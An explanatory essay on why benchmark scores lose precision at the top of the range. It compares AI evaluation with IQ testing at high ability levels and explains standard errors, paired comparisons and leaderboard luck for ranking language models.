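# Measuring AI capability when test scores no longer rank the best systems reliably

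## What a test score can tell us about an AI system

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems compare them mainly by testing them. A typical test has a fixed set of questions and a rule for marking the answers, and the result is a percentage. Suppose two language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and respond in writing) take the same 200-question test. Model A scores 97% and model B scores 96%. Which model is more capable?

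On a test of 200 questions, model A answered 194 correctly and model B answered 192. Luck alone could easily produce a difference that small on a test of this length. Even a gap too large to be luck would not settle how the models compare, because the questions may have little to do with the work either model will do. The test may also be too easy. If both models can answer nearly every question, few are left on which the better model could show a larger advantage.

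### What the percentage describes

A *benchmark* is a test made up of a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that a benchmark must also capture enough of a system's intended setting to predict how well the system will do there.

Each question or task in a benchmark is an *item*. The items in MMLU, a 2020 benchmark that covers history, genetics, international law and many other subjects, are multiple-choice questions with four options. Items can also be much longer tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one from METR, a Berkeley group that evaluates AI models. The model has to speed up a program for testing financial trades without breaking any of its functions, which takes human programmers about eight hours.

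*Capability* means what a system can do across a stated range of tasks and conditions. Nobody can observe it directly, so an evaluator must infer from, for example, 200 marked answers how the system would do on tasks that were not on the test. Psychologists face the same problem when they infer a trait such as reasoning ability from a person's answers. The theory of test validity developed in response to this problem, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends it as a guide for testing AI.

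The definition needs its "stated range" because a claim without one is hard to check. It is much easier to test whether a model answers graduate-level science questions well than whether it is clever. The conditions matter as much. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists settings that can change a model's results even when the model stays the same. These include the wording of the instructions, the amount of reasoning the operator allows before an answer, and the company whose computers run the model. Evaluators call the search for settings that bring out a model's abilities *capability elicitation*. If a developer refines the instructions for its own model but runs a rival's on default settings, that difference may well explain a one-point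 lead.

A score also includes *chance error*, the part that comes down to luck. Some of this error comes from the choice of questions, since the test's author could have written a different 200 of the same kind, and a few of those might have suited model B better. Some also comes from the answers, because a language model may respond differently to the same question on different occasions. The International Network warns that this variation persists even when the randomness setting is zero.

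How much luck in a benchmark score matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. The same data can show that two models differ by more than chance on the benchmark's own questions without establishing that they differ across the wider set. Most people who quote a score are referring, knowingly or not, to accuracy across the wider set.

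An average can also hide whether a model fails on the same questions every time, which matters a lot to someone who needs consistent answers. The models that NIST tested averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of problems, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. Repeated attempts at the same question agreed more often on the table problems than on the logic problems, and success rates varied more from question to question. At the extremes, an 83% average could describe a model that always succeeds on 83 questions in a hundred and always fails on the other 17, or one that has an 83% chance of success on every question.

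The last term is the *ceiling*, which means either the highest score a test allows or the highest score that is meaningful given its faulty questions. A test scored as a percentage has a nominal ceiling of 100%, but about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and Lee concludes that no model could score much above 93% on it without cheating.

The same thing could have happened in the example. Say that the marking key gives a wrong answer for six of the 200 questions. A model that answers every question correctly then loses those six marks and scores 194, or 97%, which is exactly model A's score. Model A may have made no mistakes at all. A third model, far stronger than either, would take the test and tie with it. (When the scores of the best models bunch up in this way and no longer separate them, evaluators call the benchmark *saturated*.)

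### Ahead, ahead by how much, and unable

People use test scores to support three different claims: that one model is more capable than another, that it is more capable by a stated amount, and that a model lacks some ability altogether. Each claim needs its own evidence, but writers switch between them without noticing.

Saying that one model is ahead of another is a claim only about their order. Sometimes the evidence for that order is overwhelming. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, a difference too large to be luck. But MMLU scores are much weaker evidence for ranking later models. Lee notes that the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range narrow enough that the differences could be noise.

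Showing how much better one system is than another takes more evidence than showing which is better, and a claim about the size of the gap can fail even when the ranking looks safe. METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human programmer. In early 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the developer Anthropic, at about 12 hours, twice its estimate of roughly six hours for the previous leader, GPT-5.2. But the range of uncertainty ran from 5 hours to 66, because the new model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks and there were few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. Lee takes this to mean that the model was better than its predecessors but that nobody could say by how much. Even the ranking is open to some doubt, since the bottom of the range is below GPT-5.2's estimate, but the size of the lead is less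 certain.

It is even harder to show that a model lacks an ability, because failure is weaker evidence than success. If a model solves a problem, it has the ability to do so, unless it found the answer online, remembered it from training or exploited a fault in the scoring. But a model may fail at a problem it can solve. It may have misread the instructions, put the right answer in the wrong format, or refused because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. The evaluator may also have unknowingly tested a degraded copy. The International Network's guide describes all of these as ordinary problems that evaluators should expect.

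A system that scores poorly on a test with one set of instructions may score well with another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that, because performance depends so heavily on the test examples and the prompt, it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot carry out a dangerous task.

Model A missed six of the 200 questions and model B missed eight. If all eight of B's misses concerned organic chemistry, a chemist might reasonably suspect a gap and test further. If the misses are spread across topics, they may reflect only bad luck or errors in the marking key. A score of 97% is also no evidence about an ability that none of the questions required, so a model can come close to full marks and still be useless at something its users need.

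### Order, distance and zero

Whether we can say "by how much" depends on the kind of scale the numbers form. The psychologist S. S. Stevens published the standard classification of scales in 1946. Three of its kinds matter here, and each can be illustrated with everyday examples.

Finishing positions in a race form an *ordinal* scale, on which only the order of the numbers carries meaning. The runner in first place may have beaten the runner in second by a hundredth of a second or by a minute. Degrees Celsius form an *interval* scale, on which differences can also be compared. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 30. Ratios cannot be compared, because zero on this scale is only the point at which water freezes. A day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Metres form a *ratio*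 scale, on which zero means no length at all, so ratios can be compared too. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, whether they are measured in metres or feet.

*S. S. Stevens Revisited* sets out Stevens's own examples, which list counts under ratio scales and raw test scores under ordinal scales, next to the hardness of minerals. Although a raw test score is also a count, both entries are right because they concern different uses of the number. A score of 194 represents exactly two more correct answers than a score of 192, but as measures of what a model can do, the two scores give an order at best.

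Suppose the test contains easy questions, which both models always get right, and hard ones, of which model A solves 70% and model B 60%. With 180 easy questions and 20 hard ones, A gets 180 + 14 = 194 and B gets 180 + 12 = 192, which are the scores in the example. Now suppose the test's author changes the mix of easy and hard questions while the models stay the same.

| Easy questions | Hard questions | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
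|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 97% | 96% | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 85% | 80% | 5 |
| 0 | 200 | 70% | 60% | 10 |

The gap grows tenfold and neither model has changed. Its size reflects a decision by the author about how many hard questions to include.

The percentage difference in mistakes also depends on which questions the test includes. A makes a quarter fewer mistakes than B in every row, but if the test consisted of 100 hard questions and 100 that neither model can answer, A would make 130 mistakes to B's 140, which is only 7% fewer.

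Model A stays ahead of B throughout the example because it is never worse on any kind of question. Real models have uneven strengths, and if B were better on the easy questions and A on the hard ones, their ranking would depend on the mix of questions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* makes the general point that rankings are sensitive to the choice of benchmark. A ranking, like a score, therefore holds only for the stated range of tasks.

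Claims about the speed of progress depend on distances in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's index, a single scale fitted to many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the two years before. "Twice as fast" compares one distance with another. As a statement about capability, and not merely about the index, it needs an interval scale, one on which each added point stands for the same amount of improvement wherever it falls. (To call one model twice as capable as another would require a true zero as well.)

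In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no scale comparable to Celsius for temperature. On this argument, existing measures track something related to capability but may exaggerate some differences and shrink others. That would undermine both claims that AI is improving exponentially and claims that its progress is stalling.

### Why the top of the range matters

Release decisions, safety thresholds and claims about the pace of progress all concern the strongest current models. These models are the most likely to get nearly everything right on an existing test, which makes their scores the hardest to interpret.

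Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, involved all three kinds of claim. Before the release, the company had to judge whether the model had reached the second of its thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology. In one exercise, teams used the model on research problems and graders marked their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's account. The graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

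On those estimates, Mythos 5.2 was ahead of Opus 5.5, and by a fair margin if the graders judged time accurately. Anthropic concluded that the new model had not reached the threshold. One model's lead over the other was not enough to support that conclusion, so Anthropic also had to judge that the new model still fell short of a particular dangerous ability. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that it was unclear how much higher the numbers would have had to be to change it.

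## Why IQ scores lose precision far from the average

IQ tests don't rank very able people reliably, just as benchmarks don't rank the strongest AI models reliably, and psychologists have worked on the problem for about a century. Scores near the average are fairly precise, but a score of 150 or 160 is a much rougher estimate because publishers find very few people at that level when they set the scale, and the tests include very few questions hard enough for them.

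### From right answers to an IQ

The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), one of the most widely used IQ tests, has separate parts for vocabulary, visual puzzles, memory for digits and other skills. A psychologist adds up the child's points on each part to get a *raw score*. Raw scores mean little on their own, because an average twelve-year-old will usually earn more points than a clever six-year-old. The publisher therefore gives the test to a *norm sample*, a group that represents the population at each age. Psychologists use the results to convert a new child's raw score into a rank among children of about the same age.

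The last step places that rank on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and on a bell curve about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean. A child who outscores 84% of the age group is one standard deviation above the mean and gets an IQ of 115. A child who outscores 97.7% is two above it and gets 130. Psychologists call the result a *deviation IQ*. The WISC applies this conversion first to each part of the test and then to the total.

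The bell shape therefore comes from the scoring method, which would produce it whatever the distribution of raw scores. The five points from 100 to 105 cover 13% of the population, and the five from 155 to 160 cover about one person in 11,000. Nothing in the method shows that the two steps stand for the same amount of ability, so deviation IQs form only an ordinal scale. (The psychologist Joel Michell goes further and objects that psychological traits may not be quantities at all.)

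Early IQ tests used a different formula. The examiner worked out a child's *mental age*, the age at which an average child does equally well, divided it by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. This *ratio IQ* describes how far ahead a child is but not how rare that is, so it can be very different from a score based on rarity. *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities* (Ruf, 2003), a bulletin from the publisher of the Stanford-Binet test, reports that the norm sample for the fifth edition included a few people who had scored above 200 on an older edition with ratio-style scores. None of them scored above 148 on the new one. Ruf presumes that the IQ of nearly 200 often credited to Einstein is also a ratio-style score.

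### Too few people to rank against

An IQ score ranks a person against a norm sample, so its reliability depends on that sample. The fifth edition of the WISC has a norm sample of 2,200 children, and the bell curve gives the expected number of them at or above each score.

| IQ of at least | How rare | Expected in a sample of 2,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 in 6 | 349 |
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 50 |
| 145 | 1 in 741 | 3 |
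| 150 | 1 in 2,330 | 0.9 |
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.07 |

The test's publisher would need about 14 samples of 2,200 children to expect a single child who reaches 160. The actual sample of 2,200 had as few high scorers as the curve predicts. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), a technical report from the publisher, shows that only 16 of the children reached 150 on any of the test's composite scores, which include full-scale IQ.

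Dividing the sample by age makes extreme scores even less precise. The WISC uses a different conversion table for every four months of a child's age, from 6 to 16. If the children are spread evenly, each table has data from about 67 children of exactly the right age, and the top rank among 67 corresponds to an IQ of about 133. For higher scores, the publisher has to rely on children of neighbouring ages and on the assumed shape of the curve. Even the top rank among all 2,200 children corresponds to an IQ of only about 150, so a score of 160 is an extrapolation.

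*Lost* (Silverman, 1989) argues that there are many more highly gifted children than the normal curve predicts. Silverman's assessment centre in Denver had found over 115 children with IQs above 168 in ten years, when the curve implied fewer than six in all of Colorado's schools. But she had used the older Stanford-Binet, and Ruf offers a simpler explanation, that scores on that edition never matched the percentiles attached to them. On either account, it would be unwise to take the claimed rarity of a very high score literally.

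### Too few hard questions

A larger norm sample would not solve the problem alone, because the test also needs questions that separate the people in it. Silverman reports an interview in which Elizabeth Hagen, a co-author of the fourth edition of the Stanford-Binet, explained how the designers chose its items. They dropped any task that 99.99% of an age group passed or failed. They also excluded items that only children in classes for the gifted could solve. A test has to be short enough to give in a reasonable time, and such questions would be wasted on nearly everyone. A very able child therefore spends most of the session on questions they are almost certain to get right.

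*Item response theory* shows how much precision this costs. It is a family of models, which researchers now apply to AI benchmarks as well, that give the chance of success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The simplest version is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where p is the chance of a right answer, θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and e is about 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. One unit of ability above that, it is 73%. Plotted against ability, p follows an S-shaped *logistic curve*, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

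If two people's abilities differ by one unit, they will get about 50 and 73 right on 100 questions that the weaker one has an even chance of answering, so their order is clear. On 100 questions so easy that the weaker one has a 98% chance on each, the stronger one has a 99.3% chance. Their expected scores are then about 98 and 99, so the same difference in ability produces a difference of only about one mark.

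An item's *information* measures how useful it is for this purpose. It equals the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. A steep slope turns a small difference in ability into a large difference in p, the chance of success. The variance measures how random the answer is, and it equals p(1 − p). The slope of the logistic curve is also p(1 − p), so the information is p(1 − p) too.

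| Chance of a right answer | Information per item | Compared with an even chance | Items needed to match 100 at an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 100 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 84% | 119 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 36% | 278 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 8% | 1,276 |
| 99.5% | 0.005 | 2% | 5,025 |

Information adds up across items, and the *standard error* of the ability estimate, the typical size of its chance error, is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. If a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering each of a hundred items correctly, the items provide 25 units of information and the standard error is 0.2. At a 98% chance, they provide 1.96 units and the standard error is 0.71, about three and a half times as large.

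The loss of precision is easy to miss because raw scores vary less near the top. Over many similar tests of 100 questions, the scores of the person with an even chance on every question would typically vary by about 5 marks, and those of the person with a 98% chance by only 1.4. But each mark represents 0.04 units of ability in the middle and about half a unit near the top, so the estimate of ability is less precise there even though the score varies less. With a perfect score, the model has no best estimate, because a higher assumed ability always fits the answers better. The test can then give a lower limit for the person's ability but no upper one.

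The simple model assumes that no one guesses, that all items separate people equally well and that success on one item does not affect the next. More complex models relax some of these assumptions, but the basic pattern remains. Real tests also mix easy and hard items, so the error grows gradually as a person's ability exceeds the difficulty of more of the items. A single standard error averaged over all test-takers will usually understate the error in the most able people's scores.

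### Comparing 155 with 160

Suppose Ana scores 160 on an IQ test and Ben scores 155. How likely is it that Ana is really better than Ben at whatever the test measures?

If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. The observed gap of 5 points is 1.18 times that, which on a bell curve corresponds to an 88% chance that the order is right. If each score instead has a standard error of 8 points, as it might for people who have run out of hard questions, the standard error of the difference rises to 11.3 points. The gap is then only 0.44 times the standard error of the difference, and the chance that the order is right falls to 67%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

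These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve, are equally large for both people and are unrelated to each other. They also assume that every level of ability is equally likely before the test, which is false because very high ability is rare.

That rarity produces *regression to the mean*. Ana might score 160 because her true score (the average she would get over endless repetitions of the test) is 150 and she was lucky, or because it is 170 and she was unlucky. Good luck is by far the more common explanation, because people at 150 outnumber people at 170 by about 200 to one on the bell curve. In general, people with an extreme value on one measure will on average be closer to the mean on another, unless the two are perfectly correlated (Furby, 1973).

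The effect grows with the standard error. If the standard error is 8 points across the whole scale, chance accounts for 8²/15², or 28%, of the variation in scores. The best estimate of a true score is then only 72% as far from 100 as the test score, which puts Ana at about 143 and Ben at about 139. With a standard error of 3, the estimates would be 158 and 153. Allowing for this effect lowers the chance that Ana is ahead only from 67% to 65% in the noisier case and leaves it at 88% in the other, but it changes the estimates of their levels a great deal. If Ana took the noisy test and Ben the precise one, her best estimate would be 143 and his 153, so Ben would probably have the higher true score despite his lower test score.

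Lewis Terman, who created the Stanford-Binet, saw scores fall this way in a study he began in 1921 of children with IQs above 140. When he retested 503 of them at high school age, their scores had dropped by 9 points on average. *Developmental Changes in High Cognitive Ability Children* (Blanch, Escorial and Colom, 2025) found a similar decline in a large study of twins. The 1,580 children who scored above 115 at age 7 averaged 118 at that age, 115 at age 12 and 108 at age 21. Most of the 207 who had scored above 130 did not stay above it. The 388 people who scored above 120 at age 21 had a wide range of childhood scores, which regression also predicts. Some of the change was probably real, since children develop at different speeds, and the tests differed from age to age, so it is hard to tell how much was due to luck in the original scores.

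### Longer scales and harder tests

Publishers have tried to extend the scale. The standard WISC norms give at most 19 on each subtest, three standard deviations above the mean. *Extended norms*, which appeared for the fourth edition in 2008 and for the fifth in 2019, raise that limit to 28 and the limit for composite scores to 210. On the fifth edition's vocabulary test, a child who has just turned six needs 31 raw points to reach 19. A child of the same age with 50 points also gets 19 under the standard norms, but gets 28 under the extended ones.

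That difference is real, but the older tables discarded it. Raiford and colleagues applied the extended norms to 108 highly gifted children and found that 43% got a higher full-scale IQ, but the average rose only from 134.9 to 136.3 and the top score from 156 to 162. They also warn that the method helps younger children most, because older children have fewer questions left above their level. For a child of eleven and a half, a raw score of 31 on the matrix-reasoning test converts to a scaled score of 24, and the maximum raw score of 32 converts to 27, so one raw point is worth a full standard deviation. Extended norms cannot add hard questions to a test, and for scores this high they depend even more on the assumed shape of the curve.

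The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet goes further still, with extended scores of up to 225. On the bell curve that would be one person in about 25 quadrillion, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived. Ruf describes these scores as experimental and tells practitioners to expect hardly any above 160. (Her figure of about 933 such people in the United States is too low. The curve gives roughly 9,000 in a population of 290 million.)

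*Above-level testing* deals with the shortage of questions more directly. Warne (2012), in *History and Development of Above-Level Testing of the Gifted*, defines it as giving a gifted child a test designed for and normed on older people. Terman's Stanford-Binet partly worked this way, because it grouped items by age and a bright child carried on to the items for older children. An item belonged to a given age if about half the children of that age could pass it. The examiner therefore kept going until the child reached questions they had a roughly even chance of passing, which give the most information about the child's ability. But Ruf notes that the older edition could run out of hard questions for an exceptionally gifted child of 10 or 11.

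The best-known modern example is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which selected children aged 13 or younger using the SAT, the American college entrance exam for 17- and 18-year-olds. According to Silverman, students with similar scores near the top of tests for their own grade could score anywhere from 200 to 800 on the SAT, its full range. Such talent searches had tested over a million children by 1989, so they also eased the shortage of high scorers. Vanderbilt University (2014), where the study is based, adds that the SAT is useful because its separate maths and verbal reasoning scores show a child's relative strengths, which a single IQ score does not.

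Using the SAT to measure young children's ability also has limits. The test measures what a child has already learned, so some of the spread in scores may reflect early access to algebra. A few children reach the maximum score before they are 13. The method also depends on having a harder test written for an older group, and there is no such group for the most able adults.

### Whether the order still means anything

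Some writers on intelligence go beyond questioning the precision of high scores and claim that, above some threshold, extra ability makes no difference to what people achieve. If they are right, even a perfect ranking of people at the top would be of little interest.

In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) reject the idea using data from the mathematical youth study, which they direct. They divided over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% for ability, into quarters by their combined SAT score at age 13. More than 25 years later, they compared the groups on outcomes that are rare in the general population. Under 2% of Americans earn a doctorate, about 1% hold a patent, and under 1% have published a refereed scientific paper. The bottom quarter far exceeded these rates, and the top quarter did even better. They add that similar differences remain among people with the same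 level of education from universities of similar standing.

One explanation for why earlier research found a threshold is that the tests had a ceiling. If everyone in the top 1% gets much the same score, the scores cannot predict who will do best, whether or not differences in ability within that group matter. Scores also cannot predict this if the outcome is too common, such as finishing college. Checking fairly for a threshold requires a hard enough test, a large sample, rare outcomes and enough years for people to achieve them.

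Results from the very top of the range are consistent with this. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) followed 320 people whose maths or verbal reasoning was at that level before they were 13. By their early twenties, they were pursuing doctorates at over 50 times the expected rate. Lubinski and Benbow report that by a later follow-up, 44% had earned a doctorate and 15% held a patent.

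These findings are compatible with large errors in individual scores. Each quarter of the larger sample contains nearly 600 people, so most of the errors cancel out in the average, and the top and bottom quarters are far apart. Such a comparison cannot show that someone who scores 160 will achieve more than someone who scores 155, or that ability alone made the difference. A 13-year-old with a remarkable SAT score is likely to attract good teachers and special programmes, and Lubinski and Benbow argue that enough such help improves a gifted child's chances of an outstanding career. But the groups would not be expected to differ so consistently if the order within the top 1% were meaningless.

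A better reason for caution is that a single ranking may describe people less well as ability rises. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*, or general intelligence, and IQ tests are mainly designed to measure it. In 1927 Charles Spearman, who had introduced *g*, proposed that it matters less among more able people. Under *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, scores on different tests correlate more weakly in high-ability groups. If this is right, two people at the top are more likely to have different strengths, and which of them ranks higher depends more on the abilities tested.

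*Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found the pattern Spearman predicted. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance and variance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren that gives an idea of the size of the effect. The study divided the children by their scores on a verbal reasoning test and then looked at seven other tests. A single common factor accounted for 43.6% of the variation among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers, so it was weaker in the abler group but still substantial. However, the study compared broad groups of high and low scorers, so its results may not apply to people with IQs of 150 or 160.

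Other researchers have found little or no evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The common factor explained more of the variation in the low-ability group at every age, but most of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. An analysis of Wechsler norm samples from several countries found no support for the law. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, nevertheless consider the evidence for it relatively consistent, including in children.

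Even where scores on different tests correlate less strongly among high scorers, ability may not be the cause. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) used a simulation to show that illness, low motivation or confusion about the language could produce this pattern. A child who is ill on the day will do badly on every test, which pushes that child into the low-scoring group and raises the correlations among that group's scores. A low ceiling could also produce the pattern. If able children all score close to the maximum, luck decides much of what separates them and the correlations among their scores fall, even if their underlying abilities are as closely linked as everyone else's. Showing that g weakens at the top therefore requires tests that measure high ability precisely.

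Uneven strengths are easy to find among top scorers. Lubinski and Benbow report that among children whose maths scores put them in the top 1 in 10,000, some had even higher verbal scores, while others had verbal scores only around the cut-off for the top 1%. Selection explains part of this, because people chosen for an extreme score on one test will, on average, score closer to the mean on another. But the differences were also related to the kind of work people later did. Those with stronger verbal than mathematical ability tended towards literary achievements, and those with the opposite profile tended towards science and technology. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* reports that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and their pattern of abilities predicts in what field.

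The choice of test can therefore change who ranks higher. Ruf lists 19 people, already known to be gifted, who had scores on both the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet and the older edition with ratio-style scores. One person scored 142 on the new test and 138 on the old, while another scored 126 on the new and 181 on the old. The correlation between the two rank orders is only about 0.4, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. With so few people, chance error and the different scoring methods may explain much of the disagreement. But the tests also measure somewhat different abilities. The older edition relies heavily on vocabulary and reasoning, while the new one gives equal weight to five abilities, including working memory.

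## When a gap between two scores is more than chance

The calculation that compared Ana's IQ score with Ben's also works for two AI models, and here the standard error can be calculated from the score and the number of questions. Statisticians have long known the formula, but AI developers were slow to adopt it. When *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the method for language models, developers usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

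### The error in a score and in a difference

Suppose a model has a chance p of correctly answering a question drawn at random from all the questions of a certain kind. If it takes a test of n such questions, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Model A, from the opening example, got 97% on 200 questions, so its standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 200), or 1.2 percentage points. Model B's is 1.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.2² + 1.4²), or 1.8 points, so the one-point gap between the models is only about 0.5 standard errors. Researchers usually look for a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would show a larger one only 5% of the time. Equally good models would show a gap of 0.5 standard errors or more about 60% of the time, so scores of 194 and 192 are hardly any evidence that A is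 better.

A longer test would help, but slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. For a gap between 97% and 96% to reach 1.96 standard errors, the test needs

n = 1.96² × (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 0.01² ≈ 2,600 questions.

Even 2,600 questions are too few for a reliable test. If the true gap is exactly one point, the observed gap will fall below one point about half the time, and the evaluator will miss the difference. Detecting it four times in five takes about 5,300 questions. Miller applies the same four-in-five standard to a three-point gap. Under plausible assumptions about how much two models agree on which questions are hard, he calculates that 969 questions are needed, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

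In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the usual error bars understate the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model answers all 200 questions on a test correctly, the usual formula for the standard error gives zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 98.5% would get a perfect score about one time in 20.

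### Comparing the models question by question

A and B answered the same 200 questions, but the calculation so far treats them as if they had taken separate tests. An evaluator who has the individual answers can instead make a *paired comparison*, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Questions that both got right, or both got wrong, give no evidence about which model is better.

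Suppose both models missed the same three questions, A missed three others that B solved, and B missed five others that A solved. If the models were equally good, each of these eight disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the standard error of the difference between the two counts would be √(5 + 3), or 2.8 questions. A's lead of two questions is about 0.7 standard errors, still far too small to rule out chance.

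No other pattern of answers would have made A's lead convincing. The best case for A is that it solved everything B solved and two more questions. But if the models were equally good, two disagreements would both favour the same model half the time. Even when every disagreement favours the same model, at least six are needed to meet the 5% standard.

Pairing reduces the number of questions needed. If A and B kept disagreeing on 4% of the questions, a one-point gap would reach 1.96 standard errors at about 1,500 questions instead of 2,600. The reduction is largest when two models tend to miss the same questions, which is common. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, for two models with similar scores, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. A reader can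 therefore make a rough check even when a developer publishes only the totals. For model A, this estimate is 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 from the paired calculation.

### Related questions and repeated runs

All these formulas treat each question as independent evidence, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage or the same problem translated into several languages. If the 200 questions came in 40 groups of five, and a model always got a whole group right or a whole group wrong, the test would contain only 40 independent results and the true standard error would be 2.2 times the one from the formula. Miller found an even larger effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the grouping raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 points to 1.34.

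Evaluators can make a similar mistake by treating repeated answers as if they came from new questions. A model that answers 200 questions ten times produces 2,000 answers, but they cover only 200 questions. Repetition reduces the variance from the model's varying answers, but not the variance from the choice of questions. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Answering each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third, answering four times cuts it by half, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds.

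Wang found that when two models are compared question by question, variation in their answers from run to run usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several runs is often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half would have to differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test if the evaluator ran each once and compared only their overall scores. If the evaluator averaged several runs and compared the models question by question, a difference of 2 to 4 points would be enough.

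Scores vary most between runs when a model has to take many steps to finish a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and settings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults that a model has to fix. They ran each combination ten times without changing anything between runs. The best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst, depending on the combination, and setting the randomness to zero did not remove the gap. If a developer reports a gain of two or three points from one run of each version, the gain may be due to chance.

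### What ranking does to chance

The tests above suit an evaluator who chose the two models before seeing any scores. Leaderboard readers instead look at the scores first and then compare the winner with the rest, which favours whichever model was lucky.

Suppose five equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 97%, take a 200-question test. Each score has a standard error of 1.2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest and lowest scores will on average be 2.33 standard errors apart, or 2.8 points. A typical leaderboard would show the top model at about 98.4% and the bottom one at about 95.6%, even though the models are equally good. With ten such models, the gap would be about 3.7 points. Real models tend to miss the same questions, which narrows the gap, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the highest and lowest of the five would be about 2 points apart.

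If five models are equally good, an evaluator who tests all ten pairs at the 5% standard will still find at least one "significant" difference about 29% of the time. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) applied this remedy to six models that had answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Only 5.3 points separated the first model from the last. Of the 15 differences between pairs of models, two that had looked significant no longer did after the correction.

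Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much luck adds to the top score on real leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models again on each set, and recorded how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. On a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of 173 entries from February 2026, two systems shared the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck had added 0.9 points to that score. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

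The order was even less certain than the scores. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the redrawn rankings, and the third-place system came first in 26%. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* recommends putting error ranges on ranks instead of scores. On this leaderboard, the range for both leaders ran from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues placed 13 systems in a top group that the data could not reliably put in order. The size of that group depends on how cautious the evaluator is, and a stricter rule raised it to 29.

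Two of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined had a clear winner, with a single model in the top group. On one of them, a set of 114 customer-service tasks, the leader scored 98%, so even a short test with scores near the maximum can identify the best model if the others are far enough behind. At the other extreme, 19 of 81 models shared the top group on a test of following instructions that had only 50 tasks, and luck had added almost 4 points to the winning score.

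### Whether the questions are a sample of anything

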